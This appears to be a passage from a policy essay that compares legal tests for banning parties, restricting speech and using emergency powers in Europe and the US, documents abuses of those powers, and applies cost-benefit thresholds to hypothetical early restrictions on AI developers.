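The European Court of Human Rights reviews national courts' party bans under Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of association. Its leading decision, *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), concerned an Islamist party far stronger than the NPD. Refah held more seats than any other party, and its leader, Necmettin Erbakan, became prime minister in 1996 at the head of a coalition. Quimbee's case brief, *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, mentions a 1997 poll that projected up to 67 per cent support for Refah at the next general election. Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the party in January 1998 for activities against secularism.

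The European judges asked whether there was plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' and members' acts and speeches were attributable to the party, and whether those acts and speeches together gave a clear picture of a society incompatible with democracy. A party may campaign to change even the constitutional structure of the state, provided its means are lawful and democratic and the change itself is compatible with democratic principles.

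The judges based their finding of imminence on Refah's real potential to take power without compromising with a coalition partner. They did not need a date or a plan for a coup. A state does not have to wait until a party has seized power and begun to carry out its programme, because by then a court may be unable to stop it. Law and Pluralism's *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey*, an entry in a database of court rulings, lists this among the main points of the judgment. However, national courts must first establish the danger after detailed scrutiny, and the European judges then check their work.

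Refah's written programme did not propose an Islamic state, so the case rested on what its people had said and whether their statements could be attributed to the party. Erbakan had argued for separate legal systems for different religious communities, and in a 1994 speech he had asked whether the change to a "just order" would be peaceful or bloody. The judges treated a chairman's statements as the party's own unless he made clear otherwise. They also counted statements by members of parliament and mayors, since the party had put these people forward for office and had not disciplined them. Refah expelled some of them after the prosecutor began the case, but the judges thought it had done so to avoid dissolution.

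According to the summary on Lexploria, a legal research site, the judges noted that Refah was a large party with its own legal advisers, and that experienced politicians could have foreseen what anti-secular activity might lead to.

The decision is less secure than its final vote suggests. *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*, from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, records that three of the seven judges who first heard the case found the measures disproportionate, before all 17 judges of the Grand Chamber upheld them. Refah had also led a government for about a year without introducing religious law. That could be evidence that it didn't intend to, or its coalition partner could have held it back. A poll about an election years away does little to settle the matter. Turkish courts had also already closed several parties in breach of the Convention.

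### When the group is not a party

In *Vona v. Hungary* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to an association. Gábor Vona chaired the Hungarian Guard Association, which members of the far-right party Jobbik had founded in 2007. The association set up a movement whose members wore uniforms and marched in military formation through villages with Roma populations. Nobody was killed or injured on these marches, and the movement could not have taken over the state. Hungarian courts dissolved the association anyway, and the European Court unanimously found that the dissolution did not violate the Convention.

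The judges reasoned that a state needs weaker reasons to dissolve an association than a party, because parties have a special role in democracy and other associations usually have less influence on it. The state may act before the threat to democracy as a whole is imminent, once a movement has started to take concrete public steps towards a policy incompatible with democracy. Here the steps were the marches, which intimidated a minority. Vona argued that the association and the movement were separate. The judges disagreed, because the association had created the movement and the two remained closely connected.

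This makes *Vona* less preemptive than it first looks. The Roma villagers had already suffered some harm when uniformed men paraded past their homes. The judges allowed the state to act before violence, but only after conduct that affected others.

### The American line

American courts have no procedure like Germany's for banning a party. Their closest cases concern criminal convictions for speech and association, so those cases set a threshold for punishing people rather than dissolving groups. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court voted six to two to uphold the convictions of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a court asks whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability,"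 justifies the restriction on speech. He added that a government need not wait until plotters are about to strike.

Under that formula, a terrible enough outcome can justify a restriction even when it is very unlikely. This appeals to anyone worried about catastrophe, but it is dangerous because officials can always describe the worst case more confidently than they can estimate its chances. Justice William Douglas, who dissented, thought the American Communists were peddling ideas that nobody wanted. If the facts were much as Douglas saw them, the German potentiality test would have protected the Communists.

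Eighteen years later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the court protected much more speech. It overturned the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, an Ohio Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a filmed rally of possible revenge if the government continued what he called its suppression of white people. The justices held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to bring it about. The court applied this test strictly in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), where a protester had shouted that the crowd would take the street later. It ruled that the state could not punish him for talk of illegal action at some indefinite future time.

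In 1927, Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best reason for requiring imminence. He argued that if people still have time to answer bad ideas with better ones, they should do that rather than silence the speaker. On this view, the state may use force only when milder responses no longer have time to work. That makes good sense for a speech to a crowd, but it works less well against the kind of party Loewenstein described, which obeys the law for years and doesn't incite imminent lawbreaking until it controls the police. A court applying *Brandenburg* to the Nazi party's speeches in 1930 could have punished those who started street fights, but would have had little basis for acting against the party's plan to win power through elections and then abolish them.

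### Where the AfD dispute stands

The NPD had clear aims but no chance of achieving them. Germany's current dispute, over the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), is nearly the reverse. The AfD has seats in the federal parliament, the European Parliament and fifteen of the sixteen state parliaments, so potentiality is unlikely to be much of an obstacle to a ban. The dispute is about the party's aims and whether its most extreme members speak for the rest.

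So far courts have ruled on surveillance of the AfD, not on a ban. The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, distinguishes groups it suspects of working against the basic order from those it considers confirmed extremists. Courts ruled in 2022 and 2024 that it could treat the AfD as a suspected case. On 2 May 2025, after a review covering about three years, the agency announced that it now considered the party confirmed extremist. The AfD sued three days later.

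On 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne ordered the agency to stop using the higher classification until the court decides the main case. VG Köln's *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026) requires objective facts which, taken together, show that hostility to the basic order dominates the party as a whole before the agency can treat the party's extremism as certain. The agency does not have to remove every doubt, since it is partly making a forecast. Lapses by individual members are not enough if the party is otherwise loyal.

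The agency had compiled a report of more than a thousand pages from election programmes, speeches, interviews and social media posts. The judges found that two demands in the AfD's 2025 election programme, a ban on building minarets and a ban on headscarves in public institutions, discriminated unconstitutionally against Muslims. They dismissed the programme's general commitment to religious freedom as mere words. They also quoted party leaders disparaging Muslims in sweeping terms, and concluded that a strong suspicion remained.

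The judges were not certain because the two demands did not show that the party intended to make Muslims second-class citizens in other respects. The agency had also relied on the AfD's calls for "remigration", including the removal of millions of people. The judges answered that party members use the word in several ways, some of them lawful, and that the party could have meant the more than two million people it thought might be required to leave. One politician had proposed denying schooling to pupils from migrant families, but the judges called this an isolated lapse that had never entered an election programme. State agencies had classified five of the party's sixteen state branches as extremist, but this was not enough either. More statements of the same kind did not make the evidence qualitatively stronger, though the judges accepted that the number of statements alone might be enough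 in another case.

VG Köln noted that the agency relied only on public sources and had presented no intelligence about the party's hidden aims. The judges observed that groups opposed to the constitution tend to conceal their intentions, and that the agency's job is to uncover them, by covert means if necessary. But recruiting informants among the party's leaders may spoil a later ban application, as it did in the first NPD case in 2003, and without access to the inner circle the agency may never prove what the leaders want. It can probably avoid both problems by withdrawing its informants in time, as it did before the second NPD case, but that takes planning well before anyone decides to apply for a ban.

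Other courts have sided with state agencies. Niedersächsisches Innenministerium's *Verwaltungsgericht Hannover lehnt Eilantrag der AfD Niedersachsen gegen Hochstufung durch Verfassungsschutz ab* (2026) reports that a Hanover court refused in June to suspend a higher classification of the party's branch in Lower Saxony. A higher court later upheld that refusal, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Beschwerde von niedersächsischer AfD gegen Hochstufung erfolglos*. Bavaria's agency may keep the party under observation, according to Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *AfD darf vom bayerischen Verfassungsschutz beobachtet werden*. These decisions are compatible with the Cologne order because they concern other agencies and partly a lower standard of proof. The Cologne court plans to hear the main case from 10 March 2027, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln will im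 März über AfD-Einstufung verhandeln*.

Meanwhile, pressure for a ban has grown. In August 2026 at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling for immediate ban proceedings, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). Later that month the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, called for a legal examination, though they did not expect a ban on the whole party (n-tv, *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026). By early December several state interior ministers had joined the calls for an examination, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). At the time, the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund had a chance of becoming premier of Saxony-Anhalt and the party's first head of a state government. Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *AfD-Parteichefin Alice Weidel rechnet 2027 mit Verbotsantrag*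 reports that Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, expects an application for a ban in 2027.

The Cologne order does not bind the Constitutional Court, which would hear its own evidence, but it suggests that an application to ban the AfD would be weakest on proof of the party's aims. A thousand pages of offensive statements may still leave a court unsure what the party would do with power. An election victory would not resolve that doubt, because it would prove only that the party had the capacity to pursue its aims.

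### The tests compared

| Test | Aim | Capacity | Imminence | Attribution | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1952 and 1956 | Undermine or abolish the basic order; from 1956, pursued combatively | Irrelevant | Not required | Leaders, adherents, party material | Constitutional Court |
| Germany, 2017 (ban) | The same, pursued actively and systematically | Success at least possible | Not required | Leaders and publications; ordinary members if they express the party's will | Constitutional Court |
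| Germany, 2024 (funding) | Directed against the basic order | Not required | Not required | As for a ban | Constitutional Court |
| *Refah*, 2003 | A society incompatible with democracy | Real potential to take power | Risk "sufficiently imminent" | Leaders, and office-holders the party did not disown | National court, then European review |
| *Vona*, 2013 | A policy incompatible with democracy | No chance of power needed | Concrete public steps are enough | A closely connected movement counts | National court, then European review |
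| *Dennis*, 1951 | Violent overthrow | Improbability weighed against gravity | Not strictly required | Members of the conspiracy | Criminal court |
| *Brandenburg*, 1969 | Intent to incite lawless action | Action likely | Strictly required | The speaker | Criminal court |

None of these judgments concerns an AI developer, so applying them to one is an inference. A party's aim probably corresponds most closely to what a developer's model tends to do, together with the company's care in handling it. Capacity is the easiest criterion to carry over. By the 2017 standard, the regulator in the hospital case would need specific and weighty signs that the model could break into hospitals as they are actually defended, and success against a simplified target might not be enough. Imminence would often have to mean the last chance to prevent the harm, such as the day before a company publishes a model's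 weights. Attribution is harder, since the harm may come from a customer or a thief. *Refah* suggests that a company that knows about misuse and tolerates it should answer for more than one that acts against it, and the Cologne order suggests asking whether a bad test result is typical of the model or a rare lapse. Testers who push a model into behaviour it would not otherwise show, then report that behaviour as its own, resemble the informants of 2003. Except where the restriction affects speech, a regulator could reasonably act first and face a court soon afterwards, as a German minister does when banning an association.

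## How have powers to act early been abused?

A legal threshold protects people only if the officials and judges who apply it take it seriously. Turkey, Thailand, West Germany, France and the Weimar Republic all had laws for stopping dangerous people early. In each case, the authorities also used those laws against people who posed little of the danger the laws were meant to prevent.

### Vague targets

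Özbudun (2010), in *Party prohibition cases*, counts 24 parties that Turkey's Constitutional Court had closed by 2009, six under the 1961 constitution and 18 under the one the military wrote after its 1980 coup. The European Court of Human Rights has upheld only one of these closures, that of Refah.

The later constitution forbids parties to conflict with the state's "indivisible integrity with its territory and nation". The Law on Political Parties goes much further than the ban on secession that this wording suggests. Article 80 protects the unitary form of the state, so a party may not propose a federation. Article 81 forbids parties to claim that Turkey has minorities based on national or religious culture, race or language. The Socialist Party's leader wanted a federation of Turks and Kurds, which voters would have had to approve in a referendum, and the court closed the party in 1992.

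Rules this broad are hard to obey and to defend against in court. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *HADEP and Demir v. Turkey* (2010), lawyers for the pro-Kurdish party HADEP complained that they could not defend it fully because the accusations were unclear. The prosecutor wanted the party closed before the April 1999 election.

The European Court of Human Rights has found violations in at least eleven of Turkey's closures of political parties. The Committee of Ministers' *Execution of the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights* (2007) covers eight, all from 1991 to 1997, and judgments on three other parties make eleven. ARTICLE 19's *3rd Party Intervention in the HDP closure case before the Constitutional Court* (2023), a brief from ten human rights and lawyers' groups, points out that the court found a violation in every case about a pro-Kurdish party.

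These rulings came too late to help the parties much. The European Court of Human Rights' *Political parties and associations* records that Turkey dissolved the United Communist Party in July 1991, a year after its founding, partly because its name included the word "communist". The Court did not issue its judgment until January 1998.

In 2008 the governing party, the AKP, came close to being dissolved under the same rules. Ten of the eleven constitutional judges found that it had become a focus of anti-secular activity, and six voted to dissolve it, one short of the seven required. The court instead halved its state funding for a year. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Constitutional and Legal Provisions Relevant to the Prohibition* (2009), from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, traces the problem to a very long list of grounds combined with a very low procedural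 barrier. A single prosecutor could start a case without the agreement of any elected body, which was possible in very few other European countries, if any.

This abuse did not require selfish motives. Özbudun describes Turkish judges who sincerely saw themselves as guardians of a unitary, secular state and interpreted the law accordingly. In 2021, with the AKP still in power, the chief prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to close the HDP, the third-largest party in parliament, and to ban 451 of its members from politics.

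### Removing rivals

Thailand's Future Forward party wanted to reduce the army's role in politics. It won 81 of 500 seats in 2019, when Prayut Chan-o-cha, the general who had seized power five years earlier, was still prime minister. In February 2020 the Constitutional Court dissolved the party because it had borrowed about 191 million baht (roughly $6 million) from its leader. The law capped donations at 10 million baht a year and did not mention loans, but the judges treated the loan as a way around the cap. They banned 16 party executives from politics for ten years.

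Most of the party's remaining members of parliament moved to Move Forward, which came first in the 2023 election with 151 seats. Senators appointed by the former military government blocked its leader from becoming prime minister. Move Forward had campaigned to soften the law against insulting the monarchy, which carries up to 15 years in prison. In August 2024 the court unanimously dissolved the party, ruling that this campaign was an attempt to overthrow the constitutional monarchy, and banned 11 executives for ten years.

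Move Forward had proposed to amend a criminal statute through parliament, which the *Refah* test appears to allow. The movement survived, since its members regrouped within days as the People's Party, but the court removed its leader, who had just won an election.

A government's opponents can also lose control of their party without a ban. In May 2026 a Turkish court voided the 2023 convention of the CHP, the main opposition party, over alleged irregularities and reinstated its previous leader, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ousted CHP leader vows political campaign in public spaces*. Haşim Kılıç, a former president of Turkey's Constitutional Court, thought closing the party would have been better (Cumhuriyet's *Eski AYM Başkanı Haşim Kılıç'tan ‘mutlak butlan’ yorumu* (2026)). The ousted leader, Özgür Özel, now heads a separate party, which is preparing a complaint to the European Court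 of Human Rights, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s main opposition plans European court challenge to chairman’s ouster from CHP* (2026). Voiding a convention can weaken an opposition party much as a ban would, without the government having to prove that the party is dangerous. Still, the irregularities may have been real, and courts sometimes have to settle disputes inside parties.

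### Spread to minor cases

In January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the premiers of West Germany's states agreed to bar people from public service if their loyalty to the constitution was in doubt. They were worried about radicals from the student movement. Before hiring someone, public employers asked the domestic intelligence agencies what they had on file.

The main target was the German Communist Party, founded in 1968, which was legal and won 0.3 per cent of the vote in 1972. Only the Constitutional Court could have banned it, and nobody asked the court to. But party members could now lose or be denied jobs as teachers, postmen or train drivers. In 1975 the court accepted that employers could count membership of a legal party against an applicant.

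Estimates of the number of checks run as high as 3.5 million. Authorities rejected about 1,250 applicants and dismissed about 260 employees. On the highest estimate, fewer than one check in two thousand led to a rejection or dismissal. The state searched the files of a great many people to find very few it objected to, though defenders could call the low rate restraint. It is hard to see how most of the people rejected or dismissed could have harmed the republic as teachers. The figures also leave out anyone who avoided a meeting or a petition for fear of it going on file.

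Lower Saxony dismissed Dorothea Vogt, a schoolteacher of French and German, in 1987 for her work in the Communist Party, although nobody had complained about her teaching. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by ten votes to nine that the dismissal had violated her freedom of expression and association. By then the state had dropped the policy and reinstated her. Brandt came to regard the decree as a mistake.

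The decree complicates the idea that a milder restriction can have a lower threshold, which the German funding case supports. Refusing someone a job is much milder than banning a party, which made it easy to do thousands of times without a court. By analogy, an AI regulator that needs little evidence to demand information or impose conditions might do so to every small developer, and do more harm in total than one wrongful suspension would.

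### Drift to new purposes

On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The government declared a state of emergency under a law from the Algerian war, and a week later parliament widened that law. The interior minister could now confine people to their homes if there were serious reasons to think their behaviour threatened security and public order.

Shortly before the United Nations climate conference in Paris, the ministry put 24 climate activists under house arrest until the conference ended on 12 December, without accusing them of any link to terrorism. France's highest administrative court upheld several of the orders. It held that the law did not require a person's conduct to be connected to the danger that had prompted the emergency. It also accepted that the police, already stretched by the terrorist threat, could not easily handle violent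 protests as well.

The argument about police numbers, though not absurd, would justify restricting almost any event that needs policing, and officials went on to use it that way. Amnesty International counted 639 orders keeping named people away from protests between November 2015 and May 2017, 574 of them concerning demonstrations against a labour reform.

*When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026), a comment on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, describes a similar drift in fragile and post-conflict states, where surveillance powers meant for counter-terrorism are later used for political monitoring. Ryan draws on three decades of experience in such states, not on a systematic comparison. In France, the wording of the law made the drift easy, because "public order" covers far more than terrorism.

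### Concentration of power

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take whatever measures were necessary to restore public safety and order, including suspending seven basic rights. As a check, it required the president to revoke any measure if parliament demanded it.

In July 1930 the German parliament rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget. President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree, and parliament voted to revoke the decree. Hindenburg then dissolved parliament and issued the budget again. Parliament's power to revoke decrees failed to restrain the president because he could dissolve parliament. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

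Germany's parliament passed 98 laws in 1930 and only five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to about sixty. The decrees also became more sweeping. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, a state with about three-fifths of Germany's population, and took over its police. On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the parliament building and less than a month after Hitler became chancellor, President Hindenburg used Article 48 to suspend basic rights throughout the country. The suspension lasted until 1945.

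Ministers meant most of the early decrees to keep the state running when parties could not agree on a budget. But the decrees made this way of governing normal and left the same powers available to a government that wanted to end the republic.

### How common is abuse?

These cases are among the worst, so they are weak evidence of how often governments abuse such powers. Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa tried to count every party ban in Europe. Bourne reports in Verfassungsblog that 20 of the 37 European democracies they studied banned a total of more than 50 parties between 1945 and 2015. Turkey was responsible for 16 of the 52 cases. Half of the banned parties could win at most one or two per cent of the vote, although about a quarter were large enough to affect national or regional politics.

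Incomplete democracies, which hold fairly free elections but protect other liberties poorly, imposed 23 of the party bans, established democracies 19 and new democracies 10. Several incomplete democracies, including Montenegro and Bosnia, never banned a party, so weak institutions do not always lead to abuse.

The survey covers only completed dissolutions on political grounds. It leaves out failed applications, such as those against the NPD, and closures on technical grounds such as party finance. Thailand's court dissolved Future Forward on such technical grounds. A count of bans also can't establish whether they worked. *Prescribing Democracy* (Casal Bértoa and Bourne, 2015) notes that some scholars expect bans to radicalise a party's supporters, or to last only until the party returns under another name.

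Emergency powers are far more common than party bans. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) finds that at least 137 countries had one or more states of emergency between 1985 and 2014. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examines 853 declarations and identifies 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. Surprisingly, governments that needed a second chamber's approval were also more likely to do so, perhaps because a stricter constitution gives a government more rules to break. A count of unlawful emergencies misses abuses that were legal, and French judges upheld the house arrests.

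Bjørnskov and Voigt also tested whether emergency powers save lives. They studied natural disasters, which governments cannot invent as a pretext, in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After allowing for the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, especially where it could suspend rights. In the more serious disasters, governments with these powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political killings.

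This may not mean that the emergency powers cause the deaths. If using them did the damage, the pattern should have been different when governments had declared an emergency, but it was not significantly different. Countries with generous emergency clauses may instead tend to have worse governments. The finding still counts against assuming that a stronger executive responds better, though regulating a dangerous AI model is a different job from organising flood relief.

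Rosalind Dixon and David Landau study how governments justify such abuses. Their book *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* (2021) examines leaders who use the designs and doctrines of liberal democracy to undermine it. These doctrines include militant democracy, according to a review of the book, *Can abusive borrowing itself be abusive* (2021). The borrowing may be a pure sham, or it may copy a rule selectively, out of context or against its purpose. *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) adds that courts sometimes take part, for instance by banning opposition parties to limit electoral competition.

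One of the clearest examples is Cambodia, where the Supreme Court dissolved the Cambodia National Rescue Party in November 2017 for allegedly plotting a revolution with foreign help. The party had won 55 of 123 seats in 2013. The court, whose president belonged to the ruling party's leadership, also banned 118 of the dissolved party's politicians for five years. The ruling party won every seat at the next election. More recently, lawmakers in Georgia proposed barring former members of a dissolved party from all political activity. Transparency International Georgia objects that the proposal does not specify how many of them can join another party before that party risks a ban too.

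Tushnet (2021), a critic of Dixon and Landau's book, doubts that many reforms clearly cross the line into abuse. He could think of only a few that would, such as permanently suspending elections, and notes that postponing an election might sometimes be sensible. His warning about borderline cases is fair, but Cambodia is not borderline. Dixon and Landau set out to study abuse, so their cases are good evidence of how it works but poor evidence of how often it happens.

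### The cost of not acting

All of this evidence is biased towards finding abuse, because a wrongful ban leaves a court judgment and a list of victims, while a coup that a ban prevented leaves no record. West Germany banned the Socialist Reich Party in 1952, and no openly neo-Nazi party has won seats in its federal parliament since. The ban may have helped, or the economic boom may have been enough without it, and there is no way to test which.

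People who favour early action can also reply that the worst abuse of Article 48 came from a man the republic had failed to stop. Loewenstein blamed this partly on inadequate laws, but the authorities often had the powers they needed and chose not to use them. In 1924 a Munich court convicted Hitler of high treason for an attempted coup. The 1922 law to protect the republic required judges to deport foreigners convicted of such crimes, and Hitler was Austrian. The judges refused, saying the rule could not apply to someone who thought and felt as German as he did. He served less than nine months of a five-year sentence.

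Later officials were no firmer with the Nazis. In 1930 the Prussian interior ministry argued in a long memorandum that the Nazi party was a treasonable organisation, but neither the national government nor the chief prosecutor acted on it. In June 1932 Papen lifted a two-month-old ban on the SA, the party's private army, in return for Hitler's toleration of his government.

Weimar therefore seems to have lacked the will to act more than the powers. If so, new powers would probably have achieved little, because the same judges and ministers would have controlled them, and Hitler would have inherited them in 1933. The same may not be true of AI regulators. Weimar's officials could read Nazi newspapers and count the marchers, but even a determined AI regulator may not know there is anything to stop if it has no right to see a developer's test results.

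Even when officials are willing to act, the law may not fit the threat. *The Entrenchment of Democracy* argues that parties in an ill-defined space on the political spectrum are now usually more dangerous than openly antidemocratic fringe groups, and that existing remedies often cannot be used against them. Acting against such candidates is also risky. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), Romania's Constitutional Court barred Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate, from the presidential election after he won the first round, for reasons widely seen as unconvincing.

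### Warning signs

Five features recur in these cases, although none of the cases clearly has all of them.

- The accuser gains from the restriction. Cambodia's ruling party had no serious competitor left at the next election.
- The grounds are secret. French officials justified many house arrests with unsigned intelligence notes, and West German applicants had to answer questions drawn from files they had never seen.
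- The key terms are undefined. "Indivisible integrity", "public order" and doubts about someone's loyalty can each cover almost anything an official dislikes.
- Nobody independent decides. Hindenburg could dissolve the parliament that was supposed to check him. A court is not always enough either, as Thailand and Cambodia show.
- There is no end date. Bavaria kept up its routine loyalty checks until 1991, long after the student movement had faded, and some emergencies never end at all. The French activists' house arrests did at least expire with the conference.

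None of these features proves that a restriction is wrong. In the hospital case, a competitor might be the first to notice a real danger, and the testers would have good reason not to publish instructions for breaking into hospital software. But an order that combines several of these features deserves much more suspicion. Undefined terms are the only feature that all the cases share, and they are the easiest to fix in advance.

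## How likely and how large must a harm be to justify acting early?

A law that defines the danger precisely must still specify how much danger justifies early restriction. Economists and many regulators start by comparing a restriction's costs with the harm it would prevent on average.

### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the harm occurs if the government does nothing, *H* the size of the harm in money, and *C* the cost of the restriction to everyone who bears it. Let *r* be the share of the expected harm that the restriction averts, so that *r* is 1 if it removes the danger and 0 if it achieves nothing. Without the restriction, society faces an expected loss of *pH*. With it, society pays *C* for certain and still faces an expected loss of *(1 − r)pH*. The restriction is worth its cost when

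*C + (1 − r)pH < pH*, which simplifies to *prH > C*.

Dividing both sides by *rH* gives the threshold probability, *p*\* = *C / (rH)*. The government should act if *p* is higher than that.

The rule comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier while a tug's crew was working nearby, and she sank after a tanker's propeller holed her. Her attendant had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand (1947) reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that a barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who takes no precaution is liable if *B* is less than *P* times *L*. Hand concluded that the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours and had to bear a third of the loss from the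 sinking.

Hand's reasoning also accounted for *r*. An attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored his advice about the ropes. But he would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs that had pumps, so his absence counted against the owner only for the sinking.

Hand, who later used the same reasoning in *Dennis*, assigned no numbers to his variables. He was also judging an owner's carelessness after the event, whereas a regulator has to judge beforehand and imposes a burden on one party to protect another.

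Suppose that an attack using an AI model would do $100 billion of damage, that a restriction would avert half of the expected harm, and that each day of restriction would cost $20 million in lost sales and benefits to users. These figures are invented. A 14-day hold would cost $280 million, so its expected benefit would exceed its cost only if the probability of an attack were above 0.56 per cent. For a 180-day halt, which would cost $3.6 billion, the probability would have to be above 7.2 per cent.

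A 180-day halt would probably avert a larger share of the harm than a 14-day hold, because a short hold mostly postpones an attack unless something changes in the meantime. If hospitals need three months to repair their software, for example, the 14-day hold might avert only 5 per cent of the expected harm, while the 180-day halt might avert 80 per cent.

| Measure | Cost | Share of harm averted | Threshold probability |
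|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day hold | $280 million | 50% | 0.56% |
| 180-day halt | $3.6 billion | 50% | 7.2% |
| 14-day hold | $280 million | 5% | 5.6% |
| 180-day halt | $3.6 billion | 80% | 4.5% |

Under the second pair of assumptions, if the probability of an attack is 5 per cent, the long halt passes the test but the short hold fails it. So a milder measure does not always need less evidence, because it may prevent too little harm to justify even the small burden it imposes.

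### What a short hold can teach

A hold may also be worthwhile because of what the regulator learns during it. Suppose a worrying test result has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that if it is right, the model has a 50 per cent chance of leading to an attack. The overall probability of an attack is then 5 per cent, too low to justify a 180-day halt that averts half the harm. But suppose two weeks of further testing would settle whether the result is right, and the regulator would then either lift the hold or extend it to the full 180 days.

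The hold costs $280 million. A one-in-ten chance of paying another $3.32 billion for the remaining 166 days adds $332 million on average, and the expected harm that the halt does not prevent is $2.5 billion. The total is about $3.1 billion, compared with $5 billion for doing nothing and $6.1 billion for ordering the full halt at once.

Real tests seldom give such a clear answer, and testing is useless if no result would change the regulator's mind. What the regulator learns also counts as a benefit of the hold only if the testing requires the hold. The hospital model is already on sale, and the regulator could test it while it stays on sale. In that case, only the attacks prevented during the two-week hold can justify its $280 million cost. Even if the hold prevented every attack, the chance of one in those two weeks would have to be at least 0.28 per cent to justify the cost.

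The hold matters much more for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because a test result that arrives after publication is too late to use. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A hold on publication provides this kind of option but delays the release.

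### What the formula leaves out

The most obvious difficulty is that *p*, the probability of harm, may be unknown. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering.

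Regulators can sometimes decide whether to act without an agreed estimate of how likely an attack is. In break-even analysis, they check whether a measure would be worthwhile across the whole range of credible estimates. If every credible estimate lay between 1 and 5 per cent, the 14-day hold in the first example would be worthwhile at all of them and the 180-day halt at none, so regulators could decide both cases despite the experts' disagreement. If the estimates ran from 0.1 to 20 per cent, the method would settle neither case.

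Expressing *H* in money also hides the difference between losses a country can recover from and those it can't. Rijpkema argued that a democracy that abolishes elections loses the means of correcting that mistake. One could assign this loss a very large *H*, but any particular number would be arbitrary. The restriction may also cause permanent losses if the developer goes out of business.

Rights fit the formula even less well. If lost revenue were the only cost of silencing a company, a government could justify silencing a small critic more easily than a large one. A higher *C* could reflect Kirshner's view that exclusion involves a moral loss even when it is justified, but some grounds for restriction, such as a developer's political opinions, should never be allowed, and a court would need to rule those out before anyone applied the formula.

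Competitors affect *r*. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the 180-day halt might avert a tenth of the harm instead of half, which would raise its threshold from 7.2 to 36 per cent. If the rival is also more careless, the halt could make the harm more likely, and then no probability would justify it. Barnett, who wants governments to be able to restrain AI, accepts that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification.

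Finally, each use of a power makes later uses, including misuses, easier. Suppose that one more use raises the chance of some later abuse by one percentage point, and that the abuse would cost $50 billion. This adds $500 million to the cost of any restriction. The threshold for the 180-day halt rises only slightly, from 7.2 to 8.2 per cent, but the threshold for the 14-day hold nearly triples, from 0.56 to 1.56 per cent. The cost of future misuse therefore matters most for cheap measures, which officials are also likely to use most often, as happened with West Germany's loyalty checks.

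### When the worst case is extinction

If *H* is large enough, the probability needed to justify acting falls almost to zero. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. A 180-day halt that halved the risk of those deaths would be worth its cost if the probability were above about one in 11 million. For a measure that cost a thousand times as much and reduced the risk equally, the threshold would be about one in 11,000. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born makes *H* so large that almost any suspicion could justify almost any restriction.

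Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical. It can support the opposite conclusion equally well, which is one sign that it is flawed. Someone could claim a one-in-11-million chance that the halted model would have helped stop a pandemic that kills everyone. Nobody can measure either probability, so the decision depends on which scenario the regulator heard.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposes counting a worst case only if it is realistic enough to be a credible threat. Sunstein points out that calling an outcome unrealistic already implies a judgment about its probability. The test can still work, because people can often tell that a chance is trivial without being able to say whether a serious one is 2 or 20 per cent. It would help to ask for an account of how the model could cause the catastrophe, with evidence for each step, and to give little weight to estimates without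 that support.

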